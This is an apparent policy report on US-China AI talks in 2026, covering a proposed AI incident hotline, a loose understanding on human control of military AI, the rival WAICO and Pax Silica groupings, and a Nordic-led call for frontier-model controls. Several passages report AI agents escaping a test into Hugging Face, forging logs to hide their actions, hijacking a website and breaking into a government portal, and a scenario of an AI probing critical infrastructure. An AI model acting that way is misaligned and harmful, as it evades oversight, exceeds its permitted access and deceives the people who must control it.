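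The new format fixed the mismatch between the delegations, at least at the top. He Lifeng is Bessent's usual counterpart, and both men deal directly with their presidents. But attaching AI to the trade talks made it easier for either side to cancel an AI meeting during a quarrel over tariffs. Finance and trade officials would also need a lot of technical help to judge whether an AI system had escaped from its developer.

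Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American wording in the table comes from a reprint, Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

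| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" an SI Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
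| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Both agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
| Military matters | Trump called for arms control talks with Russia and China; no memorandum | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible"; no arms control talks |

The two texts' lines on the dialogue and the channel are so similar that officials almost certainly drafted them together. This makes them firmer than anything from Geneva, even without a joint document. Neither text defines an incident, names an office to run the channel or sets a date for it to open.

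The disagreement over the name is mostly a matter of courtesy. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two governments would need a common definition only if they wrote detailed rules.

The different dates matter more. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the American line as referring to the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, so a conversation between Trump and Xi might be enough to fulfil it. PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said the presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI jointly, which is in neither list.

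Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to a rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at one to two years, well above most expert estimates.

### Shenzhen and the understanding on military decisions

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices at their next meeting for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

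Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Trump announced the "joint guardrails" that he has yet to explain. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

But Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being. The first version would require human involvement when a drone picks a target or software answers a cyberattack. The second would let both act on their own, as long as a person had ordered the wider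 operation.

VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains either version. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control". That remark is compatible with Bessent's account, but it concerns AI in general and does not confirm a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

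It is therefore weaker than the nuclear sentence of 2024, although it covers much more. The word "involved" is a particular problem, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He warned that under that pressure, commanders could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make.

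It is unclear whether officials held their own dialogue in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, eight days after the presidents met, and were preparing it within the trade consultations. Neither results nor a postponement has become public. If the session did not happen, the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen could still count as the promised exchange, especially under the American wording.

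### What an incident channel has to settle

The two governments have to decide what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Xiao would include unexpected behaviour by a frontier model, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. The dangerous system might belong to neither country. In one scenario in Lawfare, an AI from a laboratory in a third state starts to accumulate money on the stock markets and probe critical infrastructure, and China calls Washington with only minutes to act.

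A low threshold for using the line would produce many calls about minor faults, and officials would soon stop taking them seriously. With a high threshold, they might not use the line until a crisis, when nobody would know the procedure. To address this, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. For example, a model that broke out of a test environment but did no damage might require a written notice within a few days, while an agent inside the other country's power grid might require a call within the hour.

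The two governments also haven't decided who will answer an alert. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement names the staff or describes what happens after an alert. Most people who understand frontier models work for companies and universities, while only governments can manage an international crisis. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

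The choice of agency is awkward for Washington because CAISI, the government's main body for testing models, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. Chinese officials might hesitate to describe an accident to the department that restricts their companies. The contact point would also need engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Moonshot who can be reached at night, but Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told The Straits Times that the plan lacks any role for companies.

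### If the Hugging Face agents had entered a Chinese network

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a useful test of these arrangements. Early accounts described a single OpenAI agent, but Chen reports that in late August OpenAI and security researchers said nearly 700 agents had taken part and had forged logs to hide their actions. In the spring, other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board for AI agents. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked a foreign government's system, an Australian data portal.

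If the 700 agents had entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American servers and falsifying records. A state cyberattack can look the same. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

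Washington could not warn of the intrusion without knowing about it, and OpenAI might not know either. The American framework for frontier models is voluntary and deals with access before release, so it would not require OpenAI to report an escape. The first message on the channel would probably come from a Chinese official asking whether the intrusion was an American operation.

An immediate denial would be risky, because the agents could turn out to be American. A better reply would be that the government had not ordered any such operation, was contacting the AI companies and would call back at a fixed time. The electricity company could isolate its control systems in the meantime. Once OpenAI had found and stopped the agents, American officials would have to decide how much to reveal.

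| Information | How it would help China | Why Washington might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, and when the agents escaped | Investigators could search the right period | It would embarrass an American company |
| The servers and accounts the agents used | Other networks could block them | It could expose other customers or sources |
| The software flaw they exploited | Operators could repair it everywhere | American systems might have the same flaw |
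| The files they copied | China could assess the damage | OpenAI might now hold Chinese secrets |
| The model's full abilities and test results | China could judge what the agents might try next | A competitor could learn from them |

The information in the first two rows would probably be enough to limit the damage in the first hours. A repair would also require the information in the third row, which the two governments would find harder to share because their intelligence agencies use software flaws for their own operations.

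Beijing might still not believe the Americans. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, and the forged logs would make the technical evidence unreliable. OpenAI has also worked for the American military. If officials announced in advance when OpenAI would shut the agents down, Chinese engineers could watch the activity stop, but this would prove only that Americans could control the agents. Washington would be more convincing if it named other Chinese systems that the agents had entered without China noticing, because a spy would lose valuable access by revealing them.

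Speed would matter as much as honesty. More than a month passed between the Hugging Face intrusion and the public explanation of how many agents had taken part. Officials can share facts privately much sooner, but only if a company has collected them and the two governments have already agreed what to ask for.

If Chinese AI agents escaped into an American network, Beijing might learn of it earlier than Washington would in the reverse case, because Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Beijing might also be slower to admit the escape. Americans who believed that Chinese laboratories were stealing from theirs would have their own reasons to doubt a claim that it was an accident.

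### The record of earlier hotlines

The United States and China set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a direct telephone link between their militaries in 2008, according to Lawfare. These lines have not worked well in a crisis. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

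Neither failure was technical. Chinese leaders may want to agree on a position among themselves before anyone speaks to Washington, and refusing to talk is also a way to show anger. The same could happen after an AI incident, and a fast-moving AI agent would leave less time for delay than a balloon.

Regular meetings have a somewhat better record. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, also from 1998, US and Chinese officers discuss how to avoid accidents between their ships and aircraft. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have been held twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, overlapped with the Shenzhen summit. Global Times' *China,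 US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a separate military group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue on AI incidents, modelled on the maritime talks, with regular meetings and a narrow subject that both sides find useful. Such meetings could help a hotline work, since officials who have practised together know whom to call and what the other side means by a serious incident. The model has limits, since a dispute over Taiwan in 2022 stopped the maritime safety talks for more than a year and a half.

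An AI channel could use the existing military link, as Lawfare suggests, which would be quicker than building a new one. The link would suit an accident with a military system, but it would be a poor choice for something like the Hugging Face intrusion. The officers who answered might know nothing about a commercial agent, and a call from the Pentagon could make a company's mistake look like a military matter.

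### Unofficial talks

Scholars and former officials kept talking through the years when their governments did not. In 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and national security. Its leading figures were Fu Ying, the former vice-minister who later helped found China's network of AI safety institutes, and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings. Participants in such talks can explore an idea, such as banning AI attacks on certain targets, without committing their governments to it, but they cannot promise that anyone in power will adopt it.

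Another unofficial dialogue contributed more directly to the preparations for September. Its co-chair, the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals, according to Chen. Officials and private experts, including former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, also discussed guardrails at a further meeting in Beijing in late August.

These contacts have become harder to keep up. Xiao reports that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet, and wants online meetings or venues in third countries where they can disagree openly. She worries that scientists who join in good faith could have trouble travelling afterwards. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. In September, three US agencies published their accusations of distillation twelve days before the New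 York meeting, but the talks went ahead.

### What each side hopes to gain

Bessent sees no contradiction between talking to China and trying to beat it. He told CNBC that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the rule on military decisions has nothing to do with competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the lead makes it easier for him to approve the talks. That would put the talks at risk if a Chinese model caught up, even though the two governments would most need a channel then.

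Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, argues that the rivalry is the reason to talk. He sees no substitute for direct contact between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". The Carnegie Endowment wants the two countries to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. It notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices resembles this proposal.

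Some former American officials also value the talks for what they reveal about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She also mentioned understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument is persuasive to sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology, as they did in 2024.

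Many sceptics accept a hotline but fear what might follow it. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but recommends that Washington refuse any enforceable limit on American companies. Its cautionary examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan abandoned in the 1930s, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for years. Both are good arguments against limits that nobody can check, but they give little reason to oppose an incident channel, which does not restrict what anyone may build.

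There are also doubts about whether the channel will matter. Harjani thinks it is an easy-to-achieve way to build confidence, but questions whether the two governments will use it well. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful because he thinks both sides need only recognise that they are vulnerable, not trust each other first. He is probably right about setting up the channel, but using it takes more trust, because an official who receives a warning has to decide within minutes whether to believe it.

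By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the channel was operating or that either government had used it. The two governments might keep a call secret, particularly if it revealed a weakness in a power grid or a military network. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could name the offices that would answer calls and put the understanding on military decisions in writing.

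## Two rival groupings: the World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

The United States and China negotiate with each other, but they also compete to recruit other countries. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body in Shanghai that promises developing countries training and access to AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, a looser group of partners that want secure supplies of everything AI needs, from minerals to data centres. Both groups are new and have achieved little. Neither has published a rule that requires members to test dangerous models or hold them back.

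### China's offer to developing countries

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was a statement of principles. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang added a 13-point action plan and proposed a new international organisation. The plan, which the state news agency Xinhua published as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good". It covers cooperation on AI safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, according to Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, and makes the United Nations the "main channel" for global rules. Working through the UN suits Beijing, which can expect support there from many developing countries but does not belong to the like-minded group that works on testing models.

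Xi promoted the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit in late 2025, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting, as Tanner and colleagues note. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that WAICO answered the call of the Global South, a common name for developing countries.

China offers these countries skills and technology. It opened an AI centre in Shanghai in January 2025 for the BRICS group of emerging economies, has another with Laos, and runs workshops and seminars for officials. Basu expects WAICO to expand this network. China provides access to AI itself mostly through open-weight models. Some anonymous participants in a policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues held in July 2026 suggested that China had helped other countries more through these releases than through diplomatic promises. China is poorly placed to offer advanced chips because its own companies don't have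 enough.

Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor subjects such as the right to protest in any country that uses it. A local developer can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of this censorship, but a ministry that buys a finished service from a Chinese company probably can't.

### The Shanghai agreement

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. China's Foreign Ministry, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It says the organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

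RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body that links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists three main functions for the organisation: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software. If a dozen governments adopt a standard that Chinese products already meet, Chinese suppliers will have an advantage in later contracts.

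A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The Council may admit observers. The Foreign Ministry did not explain in its summary how the Council votes, what members pay or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The voting rule is especially important because the other members could outvote China if each country had one vote, but China would probably control the organisation if votes depended on contributions.

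On safety, RCC's account of the agreement contains only a general objective, to promote "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions". Its list of functions does not include testing models, reporting incidents or inspecting laboratories.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, less than four months after the signing, which is not slow for a treaty. China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify, and WAICO was still preparing for full operation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. The other 37 countries had so far only signed.

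### Pax Silica and its promise of access

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed Pax Silica. Its first seven members signed a non-binding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, published by Australia's Department of Industry as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on a long list of goods and services, including frontier models, chips, data networks, mineral refining and energy. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect investors from dumping and overcapacity. The declaration does not name China, but Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says the project aims to reduce dependence on China.

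The declaration's signatories also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on exports of sensitive technology. This wording leaves each government free to set its own rules. That matters for Japan and for the Netherlands, a member since June 2026, because both control exports of chipmaking machines.

The main attraction for most members is probably the signatories' promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to all the technology behind AI. Events in 2026 made this promise look weak. When the second Pax Silica summit opened in Washington on 25 June, the American curbs on Fable 5 still applied even to citizens of the other founding members. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in Tanner and colleagues' dialogue. In November the new American chip rule put Singapore,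 a founding member of Pax Silica, under the same licence requirement as Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which had all joined WAICO.

### How the EU came to sign

The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU on the first day of the June summit. Some member states had already signed individually, but the Commission urged the EU's members to join as a bloc. It argued that working with like-minded partners on supply chains would create openings for European companies, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. France, the loudest opponent, called Pax Silica an attempt to colonise Europe and thought joining contradicted the EU's own plans for technological sovereignty.

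The European Commission argues in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation makes European technology more competitive and so contributes to sovereignty. France's objection is overstated because the declaration is not binding, but the Fable 5 episode, which was still going on that day, supports France's worry about depending on Washington.

The Netherlands and Germany also signed in their own right. The Dutch signature matters more to the chip supply chain because ASML is based in the Netherlands. Pax Silica's members also include Japan and South Korea, and Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement, so the grouping brings together almost all the economies that make the most advanced chips or the machines for producing them.

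### Money and projects

Pax Silica has very little public money of its own. Tanner and colleagues report that on 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, so the total can't exceed $150 million. The money comes from a fund that Congress created under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

The first project, a digital platform called Pax Pass, would record the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. It would also give each shipment a credential that ports, customs officers and shipping companies could check, so that trusted cargo would move faster. Panama will try it first. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean writes that the records could also help enforce export controls, and that the administration is asking Congress for $50 billion for the project. That figure is probably a slip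 for $50 million, since $50 billion would be a thousand times the largest agreement on offer.

Private investors could provide far more. Bean describes proposed investments by Japan's SoftBank and two state-owned investors, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala, but found no concrete public-private partnerships. There is also a training scheme with Stanford University and a plan for an industrial park in the Philippines.

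### The AI Opportunity Partnership

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Foreign Ministry published. The signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment", joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and wider access to compute. They will also explore exporting their AI technology together.

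A government can sign this statement without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* notes this about Bahrain but still counts all 35 signatories as members. Pax Silica had 24 members at the time and 25 by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

Helberg presents this approach as an alternative to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. He told the Financial Times that the compact's idea of "digital sovereignty" would lead countries to duplicate each other's investments, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He prefers "innovation sovereignty". His concern about cost is reasonable, because few countries could afford to build every part of an AI industry. But the argument also suits American companies, which would sell these countries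 the parts they did not build.

### Who joined, and who stayed away

The table lists 37 of WAICO's 38 founding members and the 24 members that Pax Silica had after its June summit. The names of the first 29 WAICO members come from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. That is an unusual source for a treaty, but its list matches the regional totals in Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), which took them from Reuters. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that another eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July.

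| Region | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | none |
| Asia and the Middle East | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, **Kazakhstan**, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam | India, Israel, Japan, **Kazakhstan**, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
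| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia | EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, United States |
| Oceania | none | Australia |

No EU or G7 country is on the WAICO list. Many governments attended the Shanghai conference without signing. It drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Pax Silica has no African member and does not include Canada or Mexico, the closest neighbours of the United States.

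Kazakhstan, the only country on both lists, signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It borders China and Russia, so it has good reason to stay friendly with both, but it also exports minerals and would benefit from Western investors and buyers. Neither group bars its members from joining the other. In Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution for AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

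Indonesia may also end up working with both. It is a founding member of WAICO, but Bean notes that the American plans for the second phase of Pax Pass include it. The country straddles important shipping routes, so a system for tracking cargo would be less useful without it.

India chose the American group, Pax Silica. Of the five countries BRICS is named after, only India stayed out of WAICO. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some commentators described Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. A country that believes this has a strong reason to join. India's long rivalry with China probably also made a Chinese-led organisation unattractive.

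In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's plans for new institutions. Within about ten weeks, more than thirty of them had signed up. He also wrote that these countries want to keep dealing with several powers, which still describes Kazakhstan and Indonesia well. Several participants in Tanner and colleagues' dialogue worried that the two groups would deepen the division of AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp. The groups share only one member, so their membership already looks divided in this way.

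### What members get and what they give up

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | treaty, which members must ratify | non-binding declaration |
| Members can hope for | training, help with open models, a say in technical standards | investment, supply contracts, access to American chips and models |
| Cost to members | possible dependence on Chinese suppliers; perhaps fees | pressure to avoid Chinese suppliers and tighten export controls |
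| Published limits on dangerous AI | none | none |

Neither group requires much of its members yet. A country that joins WAICO can still buy Nvidia chips if Washington allows it, and a Pax Silica member can still use Qwen or DeepSeek. Membership would restrict countries more if the groups' leaders started to treat it as a test of loyalty, for example if Washington made access to its best models depend on removing Chinese equipment from data centres.

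WAICO could contribute to safety through its work on standards. China is drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, and if WAICO's Council adopted a similar one, members could require it of any company that sold agents in their markets. But WAICO also exists to support open-source AI, and making the most capable models open-source could increase the danger.

Pax Silica deals with who gets AI technology and hardly at all with how carefully they use it. The proposal most relevant to safety comes from the United Arab Emirates. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a system to show continuously where its advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It would use cryptographic records instead of occasional audits. The UAE has suggested such a platform for all of Pax Silica. The system is meant to reassure Washington that the chips won't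 reach China, but governments could use similar tools to check compliance with a limit on large training runs.

A limit of that kind would need both the United States and China, and neither group includes both. WAICO and Pax Silica could at most help carry out a promise the two governments had made elsewhere.

### Is either group more than a show?

Some participants in Tanner and colleagues' dialogue saw WAICO as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also thought it had few high-level signatories and few African ones. They were wrong about the African signatories, since ten of the first 29 members were African. Their criticism about commitments is much stronger, because China has not published any obligation to give members a fixed amount of training, computing power or money.

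WAICO's supporters mostly defend it on principle. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. Chinese officials say it will concentrate on practical partnerships once it is running. *World AI Conference* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, reports praise from foreign guests, but guests at a Chinese government conference were unlikely to criticise the idea to state media.

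Basu, a critic of WAICO, gives a better reason to take it seriously. He expects China to use it to agree on common positions with other members and then promote them at the United Nations. WAICO's 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's 193, so it could influence global rules without spending much on training. This would work only if the members voted together, and Basu doubts that developing countries will adopt China's state-centred view of technology wholesale. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, for example, have their own interests in AI and are used to disagreeing with great powers.

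Pax Silica faces a similar complaint. Several participants in the same dialogue questioned what it had to offer without a public framework or roadmap, and found its budget small for its ambitions. Asia Times points out that the declaration has no concrete proposals on rare earths. This is a serious omission for a group that wants secure supply chains, because China dominates the supply of these metals.

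Bean replies that the loose structure is an advantage. Washington can make a separate deal with each partner, for minerals in one country and chip packaging in another, without waiting for two dozen governments to agree. Helberg adds that no existing group was built to manage the AI economy. These are reasonable arguments for a flexible group instead of a treaty, but they don't explain why Pax Silica has no published plan. Bean also sees few tangible results. He wanted the administration to announce investments, agreements to buy minerals or the start of construction by the group's first anniversary on 12 December 2026.

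Pax Silica could still do more than WAICO to change the balance of power in AI. If its members agreed on common export rules, they could make it much harder for China to buy chipmaking equipment, whereas WAICO's members could do little to ease China's chip shortage. But most of the important suppliers were already American allies and had worked with Washington on export controls before the declaration, so it's hard to attribute what they do now to Pax Silica. The first real evidence that WAICO matters would be a budget and ratification by a large member that also has good relations with Washington, such as Indonesia.

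## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the United Nations

Some governments want a rule that developers must test dangerous models before releasing them, which neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has written. On 21 September 2026, two days before Xi arrived in Washington, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement calling for one (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to study a new international institution. The statement is not binding, and the United States, China and Britain did not sign it.

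### The three demands

The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment. They also ask for independent evaluation by qualified people with "sufficient access". But only a government can make testing mandatory, and the leaders do not promise to pass such laws. They also do not specify which models need testing, which dangers to test for, who qualifies as an evaluator or what happens when a model fails.

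Evaluators' access to models may be the hardest of these issues to settle. An evaluator who can only query the finished model learns much less than one who can read its hidden reasoning or switch off its safeguards. But hidden reasoning is among the things American companies most want to protect from distillation.

A test before release can also come too late. The leaders cite AI systems that recently got round testing safeguards and broke into real systems. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applies only at release might not have prevented this intrusion. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to need a licence to develop a model as well as to release it (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

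**Shared incident reports.** The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to develop common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They do not define a serious incident, say who would receive the reports or set a deadline. They also do not say whether every country would see every report, although a report explaining how an agent broke into a network could help other attackers. Eight signatory countries belong to the EU and could offer the rules in its AI Act as a starting point, since the Act already requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. The leaders also want all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but do not say who would pay.

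The leaders ask UN members to "explore creating" an international body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. This wording commits nobody to more than studying the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and the testing regime.

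A capability threshold might be a model's ability to copy itself to new machines without help. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures training compute, which a company can estimate in advance. Finding a dangerous ability requires testing, and governments learn of it only if the tester reports it. The institution would therefore need good testing and honest reporting before it could convene anyone. It is also unclear whether the states, once they met, would hear a briefing, agree on a pause, or do something in between.

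Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But it grew out of a proposal US President Dwight Eisenhower made to the UN in 1953, and Trump has made no similar offer for AI.

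The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the signatories do not ask for a slowdown. Støre came closer to asking for one in the President of the Republic of Finland's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

### Who signed, and who did not

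On the day of the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Press counts vary from 20 to 22 countries, partly because some reporters confused leaders with countries.

| Region | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, European Commission |
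| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Americas and Oceania | Australia, Canada |

Three countries on the list, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, are founding members of the Chinese-led WAICO. Eight, including Kazakhstan, belong to the American-led Pax Silica. Joining a group led by China or the United States has therefore not stopped governments from asking for controls on both.

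France is not on the Finnish list. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also listed France as absent, along with Japan and India. France's absence is surprising because President Emmanuel Macron had discussed AI regulation with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, shortly before the launch, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

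The American government has explained its position on global rules, but not its absence from this list. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the same week that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) observes that the proposed institution sounds much like the scheme Trump described.

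China gave no public reason for staying out. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that he wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Beijing therefore does not share Washington's objection to a UN role. But Fu's remarks do not show that China would let independent evaluators examine its companies' models. A framework that needs consensus would also allow any large state to block what it disliked.

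Britain gave no official reason either. Prime Minister Andy Burnham welcomed Norway's proposal and said his own plan for the G20 would bring such initiatives together, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who urged Burnham to sign, said he thought Britain wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Jones saw no reason why that should prevent Britain from signing.

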